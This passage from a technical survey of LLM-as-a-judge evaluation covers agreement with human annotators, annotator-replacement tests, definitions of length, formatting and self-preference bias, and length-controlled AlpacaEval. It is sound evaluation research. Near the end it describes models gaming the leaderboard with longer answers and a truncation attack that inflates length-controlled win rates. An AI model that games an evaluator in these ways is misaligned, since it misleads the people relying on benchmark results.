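To pass the first stage, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three annotators, and 36 models did. That threshold isn't very demanding. The annotators' agreement was about 0.79, and if that were their pairwise correlation, the formula above would give a typical annotator a correlation of about 0.84 with the average of the other two.

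In the second stage, Han and colleagues computed each judge's kappa with every annotator, took the average, and compared it with the kappas between annotators, which averaged 0.801:

$$z=\frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

A judge counted as "human-like" if $z$ lay between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 36 models that had passed the first stage, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. These 27 formed the top tier, and the other nine missed it. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation, at 0.880, while the chat version of GPT-5 got 0.809.

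The split between human-like and super-consistent judges isn't very reliable. The four super-consistent models had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above the human average, and the standard deviation in the formula comes from only three pairs of annotators. A cut-off of 1.5 instead of 1 would make all four human-like. The finding that about half of the models judged factual answers roughly as well as a trained person is more reliable, but it doesn't extend to questions of taste, which have no answer key.

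### Judges that agree with each other

Developers sometimes check a judge against other judges, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether this works. They collected scores from 42 judges (15 base models and 27 variants they had adapted by training or prompting) on two sets of questions and answers from India, covering eight languages. The main comparison with people uses 1,182 of these answers, on health, finance and everyday life, which three people and five judges had all scored.

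The test treats scores as directions in space. For one rubric, it works like this:

1. List a judge's scores on all the answers, subtract the judge's average from each, and do the same for the people. Each list is now an arrow with as many coordinates as there are answers.
2. Measure the angle between two arrows, which is $\theta = \arccos|r|$. A correlation of 1 gives 0°, 0.5 gives 60°, and no correlation gives 90°.
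3. Hold out one rater and average the other two. Measure the angle from the judge to that average and from the held-out rater to the same average. The rater's angle is the human floor that a judge has to reach.
4. Shuffle the human scores among the answers 500 times and measure the angle each time, to see what chance would give.
5. Compare how much of the scale the judge uses with how much people use, by dividing the standard deviation of the judge's scores by that of a typical rater. Across several rubrics, also count how many independent directions cover 95% of the variation in the judge's scores.
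6. Report three correlations together: judges with judges, judges with people, and people with people.

The task quality rubric measured whether an answer met checkable requirements. The researchers considered the other two rubrics, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, subjective.

| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges with judges | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
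| People with people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Judges with people | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Judges' share of human agreement | 88% | 58% | 66% |
| Judge's angle | 60.7° | 75.4° | 73.1° |
| Held-out person's angle | 56.4° | 64.4° | 63.8° |

On the subjective rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the judges' agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the human level. Most of this gap disappeared on task quality. Chance would give an angle of nearly 89°, and every judge did better than all 500 shuffles on every rubric, so the judges picked up part of what people cared about.

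The three correlations show that judges and people had partly different opinions. If everyone were giving a noisy reading of one shared opinion, the correlation between judges and people on linguistic acceptability would be about $\sqrt{0.356 \times 0.357} = 0.356$, but it was 0.207. Dividing 0.207 by 0.356 gives an estimated correlation of 0.58 between the judges' shared opinion and the people's shared opinion. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The angles in the table are the same correlations expressed in degrees, so they add no further evidence.

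Adding judges to a panel reduces their individual errors but does little about an opinion they all share. Averaging the five judges brought their angle on linguistic acceptability down from 75.4° to 67.6°. Mukherjee and colleagues project that it would fall no lower than 66.5° with an unlimited number of similar judges, which is still wider than the 64.4° of a single held-out person. This comparison favours the judges, because averaging removes noise from the panel's ratings but not from the single person's. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the held-out person.

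We can't tell from the numbers whether the LLM judges or the people are right. An LLM judge may have caught a hallucination that all three people missed, and Mukherjee and colleagues accept that ambiguous items or noisy labels could explain part of the difference between rubrics. The contrast is also based on only one verifiable rubric. Among the eight languages, the gap between judge–judge and judge–human correlation ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

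Results were much worse on the other set of questions, which covered community health. When choosing the better of two answers, judges had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The data pooled labels from 15 annotators without recording who gave which label, so the annotators' agreement with each other can't be calculated and may have been just as low.

Before fine-tuning on human labels, three open models spread their scores only about a third as widely as people did. Afterwards they spread them slightly more widely than people, but their average correlation with people rose only from 0.081 to 0.129. They had learned how widely to spread their scores, but little about which answers deserved high ones. A conversion like the one by van den Burg and colleagues can correct a judge's use of the scale, but it can't fix a judge that puts answers in the wrong order.

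### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

Two judges with the same overall agreement may fail on different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether the summaries that people find hard to rate are also the ones that models find hard. They gave 17 open models the 1,600 SummEval summaries and fitted the same statistical model to the judges' ratings and to those of eight people, separately for each group:

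$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)}=\theta_i-s_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

A summary's chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores rises with its quality $\theta_i$. It falls with the rater's severity $s_r$, the difficulty $\delta_d$ of scoring well on the criterion being rated (such as coherence), and the threshold $\tau_c$ between the two scores. A 3 from a strict rater can therefore indicate the same quality as a 4 from a lenient one.

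The fitted model predicts a score for every rating. If it predicts 4.2 and the rater gives 2, the two differ by 2.2. Cong and colleagues average these differences over all the raters in a group and call the result residual hardness. A bad summary can still be easy to rate if everyone gives it the low score the model predicts.

When the researchers looked at each summary and each of the four qualities separately, the correlation between judges and people was 0.37 for the quality of summaries but only 0.15 for hardness. The rank correlation for hardness, which is based only on order, was 0.09. Using only the three human experts and the seven larger judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 and left the one for hardness at 0.09.

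The mismatch depended on the criterion. Consistency, meaning whether the summary sticks to the facts of the article, was hard for judges in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%. Coherence was hard for judges in 34.8% of cases and for people in 57.3%.

The low correlation for hardness is partly due to noise. Averaging eight people's misses gives only a rough estimate of how hard an item is, and averaging three is worse, so even two panels of people would probably not agree closely on which items are hard. The correlation therefore needs a human ceiling, just as agreement on quality does. The differences between consistency and coherence are harder to attribute to noise, because each covers 1,600 summaries. These differences matter to anyone who sends only the difficult cases to human reviewers. If those cases are chosen by how much the judges disagree, reviewers will see many consistency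 checks that people find easier and fewer of the coherence questions that people disagree on.

### Tests for replacing a person

None of these statistics has an agreed pass mark, so *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with a held-out rater into a yes-or-no test. At least three human annotators label the same sample of items. The researcher leaves out annotator $j$ and checks, item by item, whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as $j$ does. The share of items where it does is $p_j^{\text{judge}}$, and the share where $j$ does at least as well as the judge is $p_j^{\text{person}}$, so ties count towards both.

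Suppose three annotators choose A, a fourth chooses B, and the judge chooses A. The judge wins against the annotator who chose B, because it agrees with all three of the others and she agrees with none. It ties with each annotator who chose A, because both agree with two of the remaining three.

The judge beats annotator $j$ if a significance test supports

$$p_j^{\text{judge}} > p_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

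The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The study tested six models on ten datasets. With no examples in the prompt, all six passed at predicting the star ratings in restaurant reviews, and none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result is surprising because in 2023 GPT-4 had agreed with people on that benchmark as often as they agreed with each other. But the sample had only 120 comparisons with about two experts on each, so leaving out one expert usually left a single person to compare with. GPT-4o did at least as well as a random expert on 77% of the MT-Bench items, and it may have failed because the sample was too small. Failing this test doesn't show that a judge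 is worse than a person.

Calderon and colleagues also worked out that the best possible judge would always return the majority verdict for categories and the average for numerical ratings. The majority verdict ties with a held-out annotator who voted for it and beats one who didn't, because more of the other annotators hold the majority view than hers. The test is therefore unsuitable for choosing a judge that is meant to reproduce disagreement among raters.

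The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues, including all three developers of the earlier test, removed this requirement in November 2026. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. It repeats this on resampled items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.6, the disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

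Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 47%. The task mattered more than the prompt. No judge passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

At the other extreme, where people barely agree with each other, passing the test means very little. On five sets of preferences between generated images, videos or voices, the human alpha was between 0.01 and 0.12. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because random answers do little to lower agreement that is already close to chance. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. They also simulated annotators from two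 groups with different views, and a judge that followed the larger group passed easily. To protect the smaller group, a developer has to run the test on each group separately.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares LLM judges with people on an unusually hard task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers read each set and scored its proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

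The human ceiling rose considerably as the benchmark was developed. Researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched those of the other pair of researchers 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77%. Because the ceiling depends on which items are selected, a judge's score on one selection can't be compared with a human score on another.

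The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. It is debatable whether this can be compared fairly with the researchers' 77%. To calculate the 77%, Baig and colleagues drew a random researcher's score for each proposal from the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people, while the model saw both proposals side by side. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, which suggests that 77% is, if anything, a little low. But the researchers, unlike the model, had discussed the proposals with a colleague before settling their scores.

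Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score below 40% or above 60% about one time in twenty, so the benchmark is too small to rank these models against each other. It still shows that all of them are well short of 77%.

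## Two meanings of bias in a judge

When a judge disagrees with people, it may just be making mistakes. Researchers call a judge biased when a feature of the answers, such as length or formatting, pushes its verdicts in one direction. They have two tests for whether such a push counts as bias, and some papers use both.

Under the zero-effect standard, a judge is biased if the feature influences its verdict at all. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* by separating how well each answer does the task from features unrelated to it, such as tone or layout. The judge is biased if changing those features systematically changes its verdict while the quality of the answers stays fixed.

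Under the human-matched standard, a judge is biased only if a feature of an answer affects its preferences differently from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) apply this standard to pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They argue that a model should ideally prefer the version with the feature about as often as people do.

### When removing an effect widens the gap

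Suppose answer A has the feature and answer B doesn't. Let $q$ stand for everything else that favours A, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B). The feature adds $h$ for people and $l$ for the judge:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{people}}(A)}{P_{\text{people}}(B)} = q + h, \qquad \log\frac{P_{\text{judge}}(A)}{P_{\text{judge}}(B)} = q + l$$

The zero-effect standard requires $l = 0$ and the human-matched standard requires $l = h$. A judge can meet both only if people don't care about the feature ($h = 0$).

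The gap between judge and people is $|l - h|$. Setting $l$ to zero changes it to $|h|$, so removal widens the gap exactly when $|l - h| < |h|$. For positive $h$ this means $-h < l - h < h$, and adding $h$ throughout gives

$$0 < l < 2h$$

For negative $h$, the range is $2h < l < 0$. At either end of the range, removal does not change the size of the gap.

Take $h = 0.5$, so that people choose the answer with the feature 62% of the time when the two are otherwise equal:

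| Judge | $l$ | How often it chooses the feature | Gap now | Gap after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overshoots a lot | 1.5 | 82% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Overshoots a little | 0.8 | 69% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Matches people | 0.5 | 62% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Undershoots | 0.2 | 55% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Opposes people | −0.4 | 40% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

So a judge can like a feature more than people do and still be closer to them than a judge that ignores it.

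This derivation assumes that the feature shifts every pair by the same amount, that the correction removes only this shift, and that the judge and people agree on $q$. The last assumption is the least realistic. If a judge undervalues accuracy and long answers tend to be more accurate, its excess preference for length partly compensates, and removing that preference does more harm than the formula predicts. Also, $h$ is an average over readers, so removing the shift brings the judge closer to a reader who doesn't care about the feature, even when it moves the judge away from the average reader.

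The upper limit of $2h$ depends on measuring the gap in log-odds. Suppose people choose the feature 80% of the time on otherwise equal pairs, and a judge likes it more than they do. Removing the judge's preference brings it closer to people in log-odds if it chose the feature more than 94% of the time. Removal never brings it closer in percentage points, because a judge at 50% is 30 points from people, while even one that always chose the feature would be only 20 points from them.

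### Longer answers and padded answers

In a test of AI models that hold spoken conversations, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, had people and three LLM judges choose between pairs of answers, and counted how often each chose the longer one:

| | Chose the longer answer | Longer minus shorter, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 56.5% | 12.9 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 17.3 |
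| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 4.1 |

If 56.5% is people's true rate, the range from 0 to $2h$ runs from 50% to about 63%, and all three judges fall within it. Qwen is now 2.1 points from people's rate, GPT-4o 0.6 and Gemini 4.5. Removing the effect of length would leave each of them 6.5 points away.

Du and colleagues present the 17.3 figure as evidence that LLM judges in general overvalue length, but it applies only to Qwen, and Gemini favoured longer answers less than people did. Even Qwen's difference from people could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (56.7% to 60.6% for Qwen, 53.6% to 59.3% for people). The same uncertainty affects the case against removing the length effect. If people's true rate were 53.6%, the range would end at 57%, and removing the effect would bring Qwen slightly closer to them.

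A bigger problem is that these answers differed in more than length. A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so the 56.5% doesn't measure preference for length alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They had GPT-4o lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then shorten the result, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs. They preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. People seem to like long answers but dislike padding, so removing a judge's preference for padding brings it closer to human judgement.

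The researchers did the same for lists and other structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the feature, which pushed down the models' preference for all five features. This should help where a model liked the feature more than people did, and hurt where it didn't. The results all went in the expected direction:

| Feature | Before training, compared with people | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% interval) |
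| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | Liked it equally | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | Liked it less | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Length | Liked it more | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | Liked it more | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | Liked it more | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Only the last two changes are clearly different from zero. The results are good evidence that a correction helps when a model's preference for something is much stronger than people's, and weak evidence that it hurts when the two already match.

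The jargon result also shows that a judge can nearly meet the zero-effect standard and still differ widely from people. Before training, the reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is almost no preference, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Training lowered the models' rate to about 22%, while a correction that aimed for zero effect would have barely changed it.

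### Pairs on which "tie" is the right answer

Soumik tested five judges on pairs built around the zero-effect standard. The pairs come from 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same answer in markdown and in plain prose, as well as a short answer and an expanded version meant to add no new facts. Another set of pairs shows the same answer twice. In the dataset, "tie" counts as the right verdict on all of these pairs.

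A judge's bias score for a feature is

$$b = P(\text{prefers the version with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the other version})$$

It is 1 if the judge always prefers the version with the feature, −1 if it always prefers the other version, and 0 if it always calls a tie or splits its choices evenly. Markdown at first always came first, so Soumik repeated those pairs in reverse order and averaged the results. With a plain prompt, the judges scored as follows:

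| Judge | Markdown | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position scores never exceeded 0.04. The length scores are less reliable than the others, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. In another 25 pairs, the judges compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and they chose the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. The judges, including the three that also reward padding, can therefore recognize completeness.

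Treating "tie" as the correct verdict assumes that markdown doesn't improve an answer, but headings and lists may make it easier to read. To check this, the two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, each judged 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If a judge should match human preferences, the target score on these pairs is about 0.13 rather than 0. GPT-4o scored 0.13. It chose markdown in 53% of the pairs, prose in 40% and neither in the rest.

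If people's true rate is 57%, the range from 0 to $2h$ ends at 64%. The other four judges are beyond it, so removing their preference for markdown would bring them closer to people. But 60 verdicts from two annotators are too few to distinguish 57% from 50%. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 70%, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. If people have no preference, removal is right under both standards. If the true rate is 70%, the range ends at about 84%, and removal would move Claude, at 83%, further from people. The two Gemini models, at 90% and 97%, would still be outside the range. So would Llama if ties don't count, because it chose prose in only 3% of the pairs and called a tie whenever it chose neither prose nor markdown.

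A single number probably can't describe people's preference for formatting. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the more structured version about nine times in ten, but nobody measured people's preferences topic by topic. The judges' preferences did vary by topic. Claude chose markdown in every mathematics pair but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). If people also prefer lists in mathematics and prose in stories, subtracting one average effect would be wrong for both topics.

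### Strategies that don't target the feature

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, most of them meant to reduce bias. One is position swapping, with the same rule for ties as in the original MT-Bench study. In another, the judge uses a rubric to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. In a third, it writes a step-by-step analysis before giving its verdict. The combined strategy uses both the rubric and the analysis, with the answers shown in both orders.

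None of these is aimed at markdown or length. The combined strategy raised agreement with people on MT-Bench for four of the five judges, but those four also became fonder of longer answers:

| Judge | Agreement with people, plain → combined | Length score, plain → combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
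| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, and its markdown score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis alone, however, reduced Claude's markdown score to 0.49 and raised its agreement to 65.2%. It also reduced Gemini Pro's markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60, but Gemini Pro's agreement barely changed.

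Part of the gain for Flash and Llama probably comes from ties. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Flash and Llama called ties in about 4% with the plain prompt, and in 16% and 20% respectively with the combined strategy. Ties can't explain Claude's gain, because it called fewer of them under the combined strategy. Extra ties can only lower agreement on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Position swapping alone cut GPT-4o's agreement on that set from 73.4% to 62.3%.

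These gains are improvements in judging, but they aren't evidence that removing a shared preference brings a judge closer to people. To test that, a researcher would have to change how the judge treats markdown or length and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

### Putting the feature on the worse answer

JudgeBiasBench, built by Zhou and colleagues, starts with pairs of unequal answers for which people have already chosen a winner, and gives the loser an advantage that shouldn't matter. For length, formatting and five other features of the writing, a model weakens the feature in the better answer and adds it to the worse one. A stronger model then removes pairs in which the edits seem to have changed which answer is better. In other tests, the judge sees the worse answer first, is told that most people prefer it, or sees the author's gender or race stated in the better answer. The benchmark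 covers 12 features, with 291 to 500 pairs for each.

The benchmark reports how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong:

$$\text{Bias Sensitivity Rate} = \frac{\text{correct before, wrong after}}{\text{correct before}}$$

Across all the features, the rate was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For length alone, it was 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

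The rate overstates the damage for good judges, because some verdicts change by chance or because of the rewriting. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts after the changes but gained 291, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504, or about 2%. GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 and gained 118, which is much harder to explain by chance.

JudgeBiasBench can't show whether a judge shares people's tastes, because it doesn't measure people's tastes on the altered pairs. The two people who checked a sample of the rewritten pairs were told that the added feature is "never a reason to prefer a response". Suppose the better answer leads by $q$ and the feature favours the worse one. The judge changes its preference if the weight it gives the feature, $l$, is greater than $q$, and people change theirs if the weight they give it, $h$, is greater than $q$. The benchmark counts the judge's change as bias whether or not people would change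 their preference too.

Quality and presentation are also hard to separate in practice. In one training pair, the user's prompt was "I want to argue with you". A model reformatted the weaker answer into a useful guide to debating, and the filter discarded the pair. The filter is therefore likely to remove the cases in which formatting helps most.

The zero-effect standard is easier to defend for race and gender. If human labellers marked down answers whose authors said they were Black, a judge that marked them down by the same amount would pass the human-matched test.

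Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had the feature. One judge based on Llama 3.1 8B got 83.7% of the altered pairs right, compared with 77.2% of the originals. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. The trained judge may have learned to penalize the features, which would make $l$ negative, although the rewriting may also have made bad answers easier to spot. If people like the feature, a negative $l$ puts the judge even further from their preferences than $l = 0$ would.

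### Three criteria from research on fairness

Research on fairness in machine learning has a similar conflict over decisions such as hiring and lending, with race or gender in place of formatting. Let $S$ be the answer that has the feature, $Y$ the answer people choose and $J$ the answer the judge chooses. Three common criteria are:

- Independence: $J$ doesn't depend on $S$. The judge chooses A equally often whether A or B has the feature.
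- Separation: $J$ doesn't depend on $S$ once we know $Y$. Among pairs where people chose A, the judge chooses A equally often whichever answer has the feature.
- Sufficiency: $Y$ doesn't depend on $S$ once we know $J$. When the judge chooses A, people are equally likely to agree whichever answer has the feature.

A judge that copies people perfectly fails independence whenever people's choices depend on the feature. If $J = Y$ for every pair, then

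$$P(J{=}A \mid S{=}A) = P(Y{=}A \mid S{=}A)$$
$$\neq P(Y{=}A \mid S{=}B) = P(J{=}A \mid S{=}B)$$

The same judge passes separation and sufficiency, because once we know either $J$ or $Y$ we know the other.

Independence is stricter than the zero-effect standard. If longer answers are better on average, a judge that responds only to quality will still choose them more often, and so fail independence. The two standards are equivalent for pairs of equal quality, such as the ones Soumik tried to build. Length control, as in the later version of AlpacaEval, is meant to remove the effect of length while leaving other differences between answers in place.

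The human-matched standard is closest to sufficiency, at least for a judge that reports probabilities. Suppose people choose the answer with markdown 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A judge that reports a 60% chance for that answer matches people exactly. It passes sufficiency because whenever it reports 60% for A, people choose A 60% of the time. But it fails separation because, among pairs where people chose A, it reports 60% for A if A has markdown and 40% if B does. In general, an imperfect judge can't pass both criteria when people's choices depend on the feature, so methods that correct a judge toward people, such as Bridge and multicalibration, shouldn't be expected to satisfy separation.

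### Self-preference relative to people

A model that judges its own answers may prefer them because they are better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, dealt with this by defining self-preference relative to human verdicts:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people pick own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people pick other})$$

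This is a form of separation called equal opportunity. They applied it to eight models from 2023, using votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. The difference, 0.520, is the largest among the eight models.

Wataoka and colleagues also computed a version based on independence, which measures only how much more often a judge picks its own answer than the other one. GPT-4 scored 0.749. But people picked GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs counted in the first calculation, so they would score about 0.75 on this measure too. The researchers preferred the first definition because a judge is meant to stand in for people, but they warn that this definition is only as fair as the human verdicts behind it.

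However, 0.520 may still overstate how much GPT-4 favours its own answers. A judge whose only information was that GPT-4 usually wins, and which therefore always picked GPT-4, would score 1.0 even if it were a different model and so could not be favouring its own answers. Separation counts it as bias when an uncertain judge relies on how good a model usually is.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to comparing a judge's scores with human scores, which is that a judge may be lenient toward everyone. Its regression predicts the judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency and whether the judge wrote the answer. Self-preference is the extra score that a judge gives its own work when the human score is the same. Using 5,364 answers, each rated by three trained people, the study found self-preference in the GPT models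 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly any in two older Claude models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The human ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, so the regression may not fully account for quality, and a judge whose answers are better could appear to favour itself.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) take questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one and measure how often the judge still prefers it. They then replace that answer with another model's equally inferior one and measure again. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B's average preference for its own wrong answers was 33.5%, which was 7.6 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. Poor judgement of those questions, rather than self-preference, explains this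 result. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. Some bias remained, as with Gemma 2 9B, which preferred its own inferior AlpacaEval answers by 22.9 points more than other models' inferior answers.

Results depend heavily on how bias is defined. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Terra had the most negative self-preference by score but still ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers generously, but they were weak enough that it ranked them above only 30.2% of the others.

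A judge that seems to favour its own answers may instead be favouring predictable wording. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, which is text the model can easily predict, whether or not they had written it. Several did so more strongly than people. If people don't know who wrote an answer, authorship itself has an $h$ of zero, and its effect should be removed under both standards. People may also like predictable wording, though, so its $h$ may be above zero.

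## Removing the influence of length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval is the best-known attempt to remove a feature's influence from a judge's results. The original AlpacaEval grew out of a tool for developing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its developers randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because the crowd workers liked long answers nearly as much as the judge did. However, they reworded the judge's prompt to weaken its preference for length, and AlpacaEval's documentation advises against judges that choose the longer answer more than about 70% of the time.

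Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit the judge's preferences. Making a weak model's answers longer is much easier than making them better. According to Dubois and colleagues, AI systems could game length on the leaderboard in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. This argument for correction applies even if the judge and people agree at first. Length may predict human preference well only until developers train or prompt their models to write more.

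### A regression with a length term

Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fit a logistic regression to the verdicts that the judge has already given:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b)=\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\sigma}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

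Here $\text{logistic}(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. With only the model term, this would be the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model's answers. The tanh function levels off, so additional length has less effect as the difference grows. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much the model's chances depend on that difficulty.

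The correction sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose a model has $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.5$, $\phi=1$ and $\psi_m-\psi_b=1$, and the benchmark has only two instructions. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first instruction and two standard deviations longer on the second.

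| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.96 | |
| Instruction term | +0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Chance of winning, with length | 68% | 49% | about 59% |
| Chance of winning, without length | 50% | 27% | about 38% |

So this model beats the baseline before the correction and loses to it afterwards.

Every term changes sign when the two models swap places. A model therefore still gets 50% against itself, and the win rates of $m$ against $b$ and $b$ against $m$ still add up to 100%. Dividing win rates by length would usually break both properties. Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the scores of earlier ones.

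### The truncation attack

The regression can attribute losses to the length of answers when the cause is their poor quality. Someone could exploit this by cutting every answer to a few characters, except for those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The full-length answers would win, and the regression would attribute the other answers' losses to their shortness, so it would predict a very high win rate at equal length.

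When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They then added a small penalty for large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and only then to length. The penalty cut the cheater's score to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of honest models. That is still more than three times the ordinary win rate, so the length correction can still be exploited, though less than before.

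The correction can also underrate an honest model. If the model writes more on instructions where it has more to contribute, the length term captures part of its merit, and the correction removes that part. The instruction term only partly prevents this, because it reflects which instructions are difficult for the baseline.

### Effects on the leaderboard

To test how easily developers could still game the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues asked models for answers that were either as concise or as detailed as possible. These are some of the win rates in percent, each shown before and after length control:

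| Model | Concise answers | Normal answers | Detailed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
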